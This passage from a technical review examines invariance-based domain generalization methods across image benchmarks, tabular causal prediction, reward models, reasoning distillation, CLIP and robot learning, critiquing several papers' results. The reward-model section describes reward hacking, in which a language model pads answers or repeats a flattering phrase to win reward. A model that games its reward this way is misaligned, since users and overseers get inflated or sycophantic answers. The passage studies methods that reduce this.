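| CORAL | 59.5% ± 7.7 | 28.4% ± 0.3 |
| CausIRL with CORAL | 62.7% ± 9.4 | 29.0% ± 0.2 |
| MMD | 64.6% ± 10.5 | 28.2% ± 0.2 |
| CausIRL with MMD | 63.4% ± 11.2 | 28.9% ± 0.1 |

ERM has the highest accuracy on both datasets. On Camelyon17 the differences are about as large as the variation between runs, so the ranking is uncertain. On RxRx1 the variation is small and IRM clearly fails. CausIRL improves on the pairwise version in three of the four comparisons, but is slightly worse with MMD on Camelyon17. Chevalley and colleagues suggest that real data arise in more complex ways than their model assumes, which may be true. Unequal label frequencies cannot explain the Camelyon17 results, because tumour and normal images are equally common at every hospital. They also tuned less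 thoroughly than in DomainBed. For RxRx1 they reused the WILDS settings for CORAL, and for Camelyon17 they changed the batch size and the number of hospitals per batch.

These scores date from 2022, as do the CausIRL results on DomainBed, and they come from networks that were standard at the time.

A more recent industrial study, *Domain Generalization for Time Series* (Yahia, Figliuzzi and colleagues, 2026), had a better result. It treated each oil or gas well as an environment and trained models to predict stick-slip, a damaging vibration in which the drill bit stops and then spins much faster than the drive at the surface, from 60 seconds of surface measurements. On wells kept out of training, adversarial matching improved performance by 10% over the ordinary model, and IRM improved it by 8%. Detection of severe events rose from 20% to 60%. Several of the researchers work for a drilling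 company, which would benefit from a working detector but has no obvious reason to prefer one training method to another.

Yahia and colleagues give a plausible reason why the assumptions hold unusually well here. Drilling uses standard tools, so the measurements look similar in every well, and surface torque is mechanically related to the vibration. They also found that, even with invariance, fine-tuning on some data from the new well improved performance further.

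### What pretraining contributes

The test environments in most of these benchmarks are less new than they seem, because the networks were pretrained on other images. DomainBed's ResNet-50 was pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. On PACS, ERM's accuracy was 78.0% for cartoons, 79.1% for sketches and 88.1% for art, but 97.8% for photographs, even though the fine-tuning data for the photograph test contained no photographs. Photographs may also be easier to recognize than sketches, but they are not really a new environment for a network pretrained on photographs.

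In *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) plotted a pretrained network's features for PACS in two dimensions. Before any fine-tuning, images of the same class from the training and test environments were already connected, although widely scattered. After ordinary fine-tuning, many images lay in a central region where the classes overlapped. Such plots can distort distances, so they are only suggestive. Wei and colleagues used the observation to design a method that keeps the new features close to the pretrained ones and pulls together images of the same class from different environments. They report that it outperformed earlier methods on five benchmarks, even without environment labels. These benchmarks may therefore partly measure how much of its earlier learning a network retains.

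If the pretraining data contained the test images, the problem would be more serious, because a high score could reflect memorization instead of generalization. The images in PACS, VLCS and DomainNet have been public for years, so a large web collection may well include some of them. Scores from models pretrained on such a collection are hard to interpret unless someone has searched it for the test images.

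Larger pretrained models are still vulnerable to spurious features. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two models that process both images and text, with 7 and 11 billion parameters, on examples of many different spurious correlations, then tested them on types of correlation not in the fine-tuning data. Raising the share of these examples improved accuracy on the new types, which fits the theory that varied environments reveal which correlations are unstable. But accuracy on ordinary images fell, possibly because the models had relied on shortcuts that usually work. Both models are small by 2026 standards, so the effects may differ in size in current models.

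Standard remedies have also had little effect on language models. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), seven of them, including adversarial matching, changed the accuracy of malicious-prompt detectors on held-out datasets by −1.75 to +0.7 percentage points.

### Causal features in tabular data

With images, nobody knows which features a network uses, so a poor score might mean that a method failed to find the causal ones. Tabular data allow a more direct test because researchers can choose the features themselves. In *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) collected 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data from several environments. For each task, they selected the features that influence the outcome. They trained some models on only these features and others on all features, then compared the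 models' accuracy in the training environment and in a new one.

In every task, the models trained on all features were more accurate in both environments than the models trained only on causal features. The drop in accuracy from one environment to the other was also no smaller for the causal models. Methods designed for causal domain generalization did no better than ordinary models trained on the causal features. Algorithms for causal discovery either failed to run or chose features that performed no better than the hand-picked ones. Because the selection relied on judgement, Nastl and Hardt also tested whether misclassifying some features would change their findings, and it did not. They advise practitioners to train the best possible model on all available features.

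The first finding is consistent with the theory, under which predicting from the causes minimizes worst-case risk but does not necessarily maximize accuracy in a typical new environment. In the earlier three-variable example, the causal rule did better only when an instrument fault shifted the effect by a large amount. Shifts between American states or survey years may be too small for the causal rule to do better.

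The equal drop in accuracy is harder to reconcile with the theory, since a model based on the causes should be about equally accurate everywhere. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025), a reply to Nastl and Hardt, attributes the drop to several causal features whose relation to the outcome changed between environments, violating the assumption behind causal prediction. Some non-causal features had a stable relation to the outcome, which helped the models that used all features. The reply criticizes Nastl and Hardt for not checking stability before selecting the features.

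This is a fair account of why the causal models failed, but a weak defence of choosing features by their causal role. A cause can have an unstable relation to the outcome because another cause is missing from the data. For example, if education affects income differently where there are more jobs, and the number of jobs is not recorded, a model based on education will transfer poorly. Surveys rarely measure every cause, so this problem is probably common. Testing for stability would help, but it requires data from several environments.

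*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why ERM often beats invariant predictors on realistic benchmarks. The training environments usually do not identify the invariant features, and even when they do, those features may predict the label poorly in the target environment. In the paper's example, a model must diagnose skin cancer in a population with a different mix of skin tones. The causes of the cancer are a safe basis for prediction, but adding a symptom unaffected by skin tone would improve the diagnosis. A researcher may not know in advance whether the symptom is unaffected.

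A few labelled examples from the new environment can show which feature set to use. Kostin and colleagues compare K candidate sets and let Δ be the difference in risk between the best and the next best. For linear regression, they prove that exploiting the best set takes on the order of log(K)/Δ labelled examples, while ordinary cross-validation may need on the order of 1/Δ². Ignoring constants and the logarithm, a Δ of 0.01 requires about 100 examples with their method and up to 10,000 with cross-validation. The result assumes that training data is plentiful and that the inputs shift only by a limited amount. Larger changes in the causal mechanisms make Δ larger, so causal knowledge helps most when environments differ a lot. If Δ is too small for the number of examples available, no method can reliably use that knowledge.

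### Benchmarks that reward spurious features

ERM might also look good because the benchmarks seldom penalize reliance on spurious features. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of shift, following a benchmark called OoDBench+. In a diversity shift, the test inputs are of a kind absent from training, such as sketches when the model was trained on photographs, but the process that produces the labels stays the same. In a correlation shift, a spurious correlation from the training data weakens or reverses. IRM was designed for correlation shift. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that Colored MNIST is the only one of their seven datasets in which the environment clearly changes the relation between image and label.

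Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, propose checking benchmarks for accuracy on the line, a pattern in which models that are more accurate in the training environments are also more accurate in the test environment. Many popular benchmarks show this pattern. If spurious features were harmful in these benchmarks, some models should gain training accuracy by using them and lose test accuracy as a result. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that the pattern arises because the datasets do not contain harmful shifts in spurious correlations, so they do not test what they are supposed to test.

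Colored MNIST can illustrate the argument. Suppose a model follows colour on a random share of the images and shape on the rest. The table gives its accuracy after training in the two original environments, where colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time on average.

| Share of images where the model follows colour | Training accuracy | Test accuracy if colour is right 80% of the time | Test accuracy if colour is right 10% of the time |
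|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 50% | 80% | 77.5% | 42.5% |
| 100% | 85% | 80% | 10% |

In the third column, colour has become less reliable but is still better than shape. Training and test accuracy rise together, and the model that relies entirely on colour ranks first. Ignoring colour improves test accuracy only in the last column. In general, the line slopes downwards if colour is less accurate in the test environment than shape, which is right 75% of the time. An earlier paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, derives a similar condition, in which a benchmark is a reliable test when the spurious correlation reverses or becomes much noisier in the test environment.

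An average over a mixed test set can hide the problem. If colour is right 85% of the time in nine tenths of the test images and 10% of the time in the rest, it is right 77.5% of the time overall, which still beats shape. The overall line slopes upwards even though colour is usually wrong in the remaining tenth. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* presents OODSelect, a search method that finds such subsets in widely used benchmarks. A search could turn up some subsets by chance, so it matters that the ones it found were also coherent in content. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen warned against assuming that training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment.

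If few natural datasets contain a harmful reversal, benchmark designers may have chosen badly, but such reversals may also be uncommon. Nastl and Hardt's tabular results fit the second explanation at least as well as the first. An upward slope shows only that using spurious features helps on average in that test environment, not that they are absent.

Colored MNIST passes the check by construction, but only when the environment with reversed colours is the test environment. That is one of the 31 test environments in DomainBed, and the Colored MNIST average also includes two in which ERM does well. Colored FashionMNIST has the same design, with pictures of clothing instead of digits. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) also lists two datasets with more natural images and a simple spurious signal that shifts strongly: Waterbirds, where a bird's type correlates with a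 land or water background, and CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. According to the paper, invariance methods, or methods that use group labels, should do well on such data, and less well on the subtle, complex shifts typical of DomainBed.

The experiments of Yoshida and Slavakis with a ResNet-18 fit this expectation.

| Dataset | Kind of shift | ERM | IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Correlation | 30.9% | 64.7% |
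| Colored FashionMNIST | Correlation | 28.4% | 74.3% |
| PACS | Diversity | 76.7% | 75.5% |
| VLCS | Diversity | 57.7% | 58.4% |

IRMv1 more than doubles ERM's accuracy on the two datasets with reversed colours and makes almost no difference on the other two. Its calibration error on Colored MNIST is also less than a fifth of ERM's 57.9%. However, the two datasets where it succeeds are artificial, and their designers chose a simple spurious feature.

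IRM's advantage can also shrink with more data. On a milder version of Colored MNIST in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, IRM reached 72.0% and ERM 69.0% after training on 500 examples. With 2,000 examples, the scores were 91.0% and 90.0%, close to the 93.0% of a model that saw only greyscale images. The greyscale model's score is far above the 75% ceiling of the original task, so the labels in this version must be less noisy, which makes ERM less likely to rely on colour.

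Adding the right training environment can have the same effect. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes two versions of Colored MNIST with one extra environment each. When colour agreed with the label 70% of the time in the new environment, standard methods still failed on the reversed colours. When it agreed only 20% of the time, their accuracy in the worst environment came close to the median. The results differ because colour is right in 80% of the pooled training images with the first addition, more often than shape, but in only 63% with the second, where ERM can already fit the training data better by using shape.

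This makes it difficult to build a benchmark on which an invariance method outperforms ERM without using the test data. If the training environments include a strong reversal, validation can detect a model that relies on colour, but ERM may no longer rely on it. Without such a reversal, the invariance penalty may still lead a model to use shape, but validation on the training environments will favour models that use colour.

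## Invariance training for language models, reward models and robots

Most data for training language models and robots lack the labelled environments that benchmarks such as PACS provide, so researchers construct them, for example by sorting answers by length or rewriting one problem for several subjects. A model that ignores the factors they chose may still depend on one they overlooked, and a test on these environments may not reveal it.

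### Reward models that favour length or flattery

Developers often fine-tune a language model on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns from these comparisons to score answers, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to earn higher scores. For a prompt x, a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, the loss of the reward model r is

−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

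If people tend to prefer longer answers, the reward model may learn to reward length itself, and the language model may then pad its answers, which is a form of reward hacking. Reinforcement learning makes this worse because it produces more answers with whatever feature the reward model scores highly, so the reward model is in effect used in a new environment.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, use the suspected spurious factor as the environment. They sort answers into bins, for example by length, and hold the distribution of rewards constant across bins:

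minimize (reward loss) + λ Σ MMD(P_m(r), P_m'(r)),

where the sum covers all pairs of bins and P_m(r) is the distribution of rewards in bin m. This is distribution matching, justified by the counterfactual invariance described earlier. A conditional version matches preferred and rejected answers separately.

In a test for flattery, Llama-3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, was fine-tuned on questions in which the user suggests an answer. Each pair of answers included one that began with "Yes, you are right.", and this one was preferred 80% of the time. The model then generated 50 answers to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts. The unconditional penalty reduced this to 62.6% and the conditional one to 19.8%.

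Label shift probably explains why the conditional penalty did better. Suppose a perfect reward model gives every preferred answer a 1 and every rejected answer a 0. Then 80% of the answers with the phrase get a 1, compared with 20% of those without it, so the unconditional penalty penalizes this model, while the conditional penalty is zero. The user's suggestion is always correct in these prompts, so the phrase is true. The experiment therefore tests whether a model stops repeating a phrase, not whether it stops agreeing with false claims.

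In a second experiment, the model had to classify reviews as positive or negative. The reviews came from three collections, altered so that all the positive reviews were linked to one concept, such as food. The table gives the average of the individual results for three concepts per collection. The bias score measures how much mentioning the concept shifts the predictions, and zero is best.

| Reviews | Ordinary reward model: accuracy, bias | Conditional: accuracy, bias | Unconditional: accuracy, bias |
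|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 70.1%, 13.9 | 98.6%, 0.6 | 97.7%, 3.8 |
| IMDB | 73.9%, 18.2 | 57.6%, 6.2 | 88.0%, 11.7 |
| Amazon shoes | 67.0%, 9.9 | 82.4%, 1.8 | 65.3%, 2.3 |

Accuracy here is measured on reviews that mention the concept. On IMDB, the conditional version has the lowest bias, but it is not much more accurate than a model that guesses, which would have no bias. The unconditional penalty has no label-shift problem in this experiment because each review appears once with the right answer and once with the wrong one. The conditional penalty is therefore the stricter of the two, which may be why it lowered accuracy so much on IMDB.

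In their discrimination experiment, Wang and colleagues grouped chat data into 60 demographic bins and tested the model on hypothetical decisions, such as whether to prioritize a patient for a kidney transplant. The average discrimination score fell from 0.121 with an ordinary reward model to 0.084 with the conditional penalty and 0.058 with the unconditional one. This experiment comes closer to testing a new environment because the questions differ from the training data, though the penalty still targeted demographic attributes directly.

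For length, both versions had a better trade-off between answer length and win rate than an ordinary reward model with an explicit length penalty. But the unconditional penalty assumes that long and short answers are equally good on average, so it removes a valid signal if longer answers are better.

All of these tests require someone to name the spurious factor. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, avoid this by having a language model list the qualities that should matter. They then train on pairs of answers that differ mainly in other respects and are labelled as ties. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) instead rewards answers that match the prompt's intention, which improved a 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark by 3.6%.

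### Equal returns for easy and hard prompts

Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, apply the penalty to the language model instead of the reward model. Their environments are two groups of answers, which a classifier infers during training. The quantity held constant is the average return, the total reward an answer earns:

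maximize (average return) − β Var(R₁, R₂),

where R₁ and R₂ are the groups' average returns. The classifier tries to make this variance as large as possible while the language model tries to reduce it. The method thus combines the V-REx penalty with inferred environments, as in EIIL. In practice, the groups turned out to be easy and hard data.

The variance penalty can also favor making the easy group worse. For two groups of equal size, the objective is (R₁ + R₂)/2 − β(R₁ − R₂)²/4. If R₁ exceeds R₂ by more than 1/β, lowering R₁ improves the objective. The gap between groups also may not be meaningful, because the reward model's loss depends only on score differences between answers to the same prompt. Adding 5 to every score for one prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so some prompts may look easy only because their scores have a higher baseline.

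The experiments used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The main baseline was PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with a KL penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. The full method also makes this penalty weaker for harder data. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each version won and lost against the baseline, as judged by GPT-4.

| Version | Harmful prompts: won, lost | Helpful prompts: won, lost | Summaries: won, lost |
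|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 40.4, 25.9 | 29.5, 6.7 | 34.1, 17.7 |
| Variance penalty only | 35.2, 28.5 | 24.6, 9.2 | 31.3, 22.9 |
| Adaptive KL penalty only | 31.1, 30.1 | 23.4, 19.5 | 29.3, 24.4 |

Most of the gain comes from the variance penalty. Human judges also preferred the full method to the baseline on all three tasks. Its advantage over DPO, which learns from the comparisons without a separate reward model, was smaller. On harmful prompts, GPT-4 rated the two methods about equal, with 29.6% wins and 29.5% losses for the full method.

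Zheng and colleagues also tested models trained on summaries of Reddit posts in a different environment, summarizing news articles. Their method lost 32.2% of comparisons to PPO without a KL penalty on Reddit posts and 12.8% on news, but this may only be because PPO became worse on news. Against DPO and the model before reinforcement learning, the method's win rate was slightly lower on news than on Reddit posts.

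### The same reasoning in four subjects

Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, create environments by rewriting problems. In reasoning distillation, a small "student" model learns from a larger model's step-by-step solutions. The student may learn a subject's vocabulary instead of the logic, and then fail when the same calculation involves drug doses instead of dollars.

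Starting from 50,000 problems, GPT-4.5 extracted the logical structure of each one and wrote versions for mathematics, medicine, law and science. The four subjects are the environments. A parameter whose gradient is similar in all four presumably serves the shared logic, so the method favours updates on which the subjects agree. For each parameter d, it computes the average gradient ḡ_d and the variance V_d across subjects, and replaces the usual update with

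ḡ_d · exp(−τV_d), with τ = 0.5.

For example, gradients of 1 in all four subjects have a variance of zero, so the update stays at 1. Gradients of 3, −1, 3 and −1 also average 1, but their variance is 4, so the update shrinks to about 0.14.

In a large model, individual gradients are usually far smaller than this. The student's weight matrices are 4,096 × 4,096, so if the gradient of a whole matrix has a length of 1, its average squared entry is about 0.00000006. The variance is then usually so small that exp(−τV_d) is almost exactly 1, and the method reduces to ordinary training. Whether the mask has any effect therefore depends on the size of the gradients, which the published algorithm does not rescale. The algorithm's formula for reconstructing the full gradient also multiplies matrices whose dimensions do not match.

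The method reportedly reached 79.4% on the ARB reasoning benchmark, compared with 73.2% for the best of eight baselines and 65.1% for ordinary fine-tuning. The student's internal representations also varied less between versions of the same problem, scoring 0.031 on a measure of this variation, compared with 0.142 for ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy was about 2.1 points lower across the benchmarks when an open model, Qwen3.5, wrote the problems instead of GPT-4.5.

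New problems in medicine or law would mainly test how well the student reasons in subjects it has practised. Testing invariance requires a subject outside the four it practised, so the gain on ARB is evidence of invariance only to the extent that ARB's problems fall outside those subjects. GPT-4.5 also wrote all four versions, so any habit in its writing is the same in every environment and the method cannot remove it.

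### CLIP as invariant risk minimization

CLIP learns from pairs of images and captions. Training adjusts its image encoder and text encoder to make the features of each image similar to those of its own caption and different from those of other captions. To classify a photograph, a user compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a cow" and "a photo of a camel". CLIP often works well on new styles of image without further training.

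Chen, Xiao and colleagues, in *A Causal Marriage between VLM and IRM from Understanding to Reasoning*, try to explain this by connecting CLIP to IRM. The argument has three steps:

1. An image and its caption share some hidden factors. Earlier work found that, with unlimited data and under technical conditions, CLIP's training recovers these factors up to an invertible transformation.
2. The shared factors split into a class part, such as "cow", and an environment part, such as "sketch" or "in the forest". Different words in the caption express each part.
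3. If training also matches images to captions without the environment words, the resulting problem is equivalent to IRM.

The text features for each class serve as the classifier w, which IRM requires to be optimal in every environment.

The second step is an assumption. Chen and colleagues support it with a study of fine-tuned CLIP models in which some features were useful for both familiar and new classes, but those features could still contain information about style or background.

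The proof of the third step also drops IRM's central condition by replacing the single shared classifier with a separate one for each environment. The constraint then no longer excludes anything. In Colored MNIST, colour would satisfy it, because one classifier could assign 80% probability to the label that colour indicates in the first environment, and another could assign 90% in the second. The proof of the converse assumes that the risk approaches zero in every environment and that one classifier is optimal in all of them, which is the property it should establish.

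Another problem is that the theorem's objective requires the encoders to be optimal for the complete captions before it considers the shortened ones. By the first step, the optimal image features then contain all the shared factors, including the environment part.

The theory still suggests a practical method, which may work even if the equivalence fails. Chen and colleagues continued training CLIP on a large collection of web images, using a language model to identify class and environment words in the captions. The table gives accuracy without training on the benchmark images. Version 2 has a larger image encoder than version 1.

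| Model | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | NICO++ | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 97.7% | 73.4% | 85.4% | 88.7% | 76.7% | 84.4% |
| CLIP-IRM, version 1 | 95.1% | 78.8% | 83.9% | 87.7% | 72.7% | 83.6% |
| CLIP-IRM, version 2 | 98.6% | 83.3% | 88.3% | 91.8% | 78.1% | 88.0% |

Chen and colleagues report an average of 83.4% for CLIP, but its five scores average 84.4%. Version 1 is therefore slightly worse than plain CLIP overall, and worse on four of the five datasets. Version 2 is better on all five, but the comparison covers two encoder sizes and includes only one plain CLIP model, so it does not separate the effect of the new training from the effect of size. Better evidence is that five methods for adapting CLIP with a few examples were all more accurate on new classes when they started from CLIP-IRM.

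These environments are not unseen. The list of environment words started from the benchmarks' own style labels, including "cartoon", "sketch" and "art painting", so the model was additionally trained to ignore the styles that the test varies. The web images probably also included all of these styles.

Chen and colleagues also used CLIP-IRM to reward a vision-language model for reasoning steps that match the image. After training on geometry problems, the model did better on four other mathematics benchmarks than a model trained without this reward. But the theorem concerns class names, and a step in a geometric proof has no obvious equivalent of a class name.

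### Invariant features without labels

Norman and Meir (2025), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning*, extend the search for invariant features to data without class labels. Their method, unsupervised IRM, still requires the environment of each example. It holds the feature distribution P(Φ) constant across environments, so despite its name, it is closer to distribution matching than to IRM. Without class labels, it cannot detect a feature whose relation to the label changes across environments.

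The linear version, PICA, adapts principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which data vary most. For two environments with covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂, PICA works as follows:

1. Subtract each environment's mean.
2. Find the directions u for which (Σ₁ − Σ₂)u = 0.
3. Among these, choose the direction with the largest variance.

Their example has three measured variables. An invariant factor contributes (1, 1, 1) times its value, and an environmental factor contributes (1, 1, −1) times its own. The environmental factor has a variance of 10 in one environment and 2 in the other. Step 2 keeps the directions at right angles to (1, 1, −1), and step 3 chooses the one proportional to (1, 1, 2). In the resulting sum, X₁ + X₂ + 2X₃, the environmental factor cancels, leaving four times the invariant factor plus a little noise.

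Step 2 imposes a stricter condition than equal variance. Suppose two independent Gaussian features have variances of 2 and 1 in one environment and 1 and 2 in the other. Their sum has a variance of 3 in both, but PICA rejects it. Norman and Meir treat the two conditions as equivalent, but in general they are not. The stricter one may be preferable here, because the sum is invariant only by coincidence.

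Step 1 also matters because the third variable in the example has a mean of 0 in the first environment and 5 in the second, so the sum would shift by 10 without centring. Centring a new environment requires unlabelled data from it, which makes the method a form of domain adaptation.

For images, Norman and Meir used a variational autoencoder with one encoder for invariant features and another for each environment. They trained it on MNIST digits with a white square in the top left or bottom right corner, and on digits in red or green. The test images had the square in one of the other two corners or were blue. These simple images changed only the square's position or the color, which had already varied in training, and left the digit itself the same.

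Given one set of invariant features, the model could generate the same digit in either training environment. But a new environment has no encoder of its own. In their conference slides for the same work, Norman and Meir (2026) leave to future work the transfer of images from unknown environments without further training.

### Hiding a shift from a detector

Robot data often change gradually, for instance as daylight fades, so there may be no natural division into environments. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) instead uses the order in which the data were collected. The method learns features in which a statistical detector finds no change over time. The name refers to "deceiving" this detector, not to AI systems that deceive people.

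The detector compares each example's features with those of earlier examples:

1. Give each example a score, its distance to the nearest other example so far.
2. Rank the newest score among all the scores and convert the rank to a number p between 0 and 1. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to take any value in this range.
3. Bet imaginary money that the values of p are not evenly spread. The money grows if they cluster.

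For example, a bet could multiply the money by 2p. If p is evenly spread between 0 and 1, the average factor is 1, so the bettor expects no profit. But if p is 0.95 eight times in a row, the money grows 170-fold. When the data do not change over time, the chance that the money ever grows 100-fold is at most 1%.

Training minimizes the ordinary loss plus λ times the average amount of money, using smooth approximations to the distance and ranking steps. This keeps P(Φ) constant over time. Another version runs the detector separately for each label, which keeps P(Φ|Y) constant.

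Majumdar tested the label-specific version on a variant of Colored MNIST in which colour indicated the wrong label for 10% of images in the first half of the training data, 40% in the second half and 90% in the test data. The method performed about as well as IRM, although only IRM was given the point where the data changed. This variant is easier than the original because colour indicates the right label in only 75% of the training images, no more often than shape does.

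In a simpler problem with two numerical inputs, the error rate of the spurious input rose gradually from 0 to 30% during training and was 90% in the test. Majumdar reports that the method nearly reached the 75% accuracy possible without the spurious input. But in an appendix that varies the settings, accuracy was only 63% with the same penalty weight and sequence length. Accuracy ranged from 56% to 72% with other penalty weights, which is hard to reconcile with Majumdar's statement that the method is relatively insensitive to the penalty weight.

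In the simulated robot experiment, a camera-guided arm had to pick up a red block and place it in a bowl. The 300 training demonstrations came in three consecutive groups, each with slightly different shades of blue and green for the table and bowl. The test used much greener colours. With ordinary training, the arm was nearly perfect on the training colours but much worse on the new ones, while the new method remained reliable. Only the network that chose where to place the block needed the penalty, because the block was always red and the network that located it worked on the new colours without it.

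The test colours were outside the training range. The table's green value was 0.9, compared with at most 0.4 in training. The experiment therefore tests extrapolation, but only for a factor that varied during training. The three groups were also distinct, so matching features between them would have been a useful comparison alongside ordinary training.

Majumdar points out that the red values for the table and bowl were zero in every demonstration. Features that respond to red but not to blue or green would satisfy the detector, yet could still fail in a room with a red table. He therefore recommends varying as many relevant factors as possible during data collection, even if each factor varies less than it will in use.
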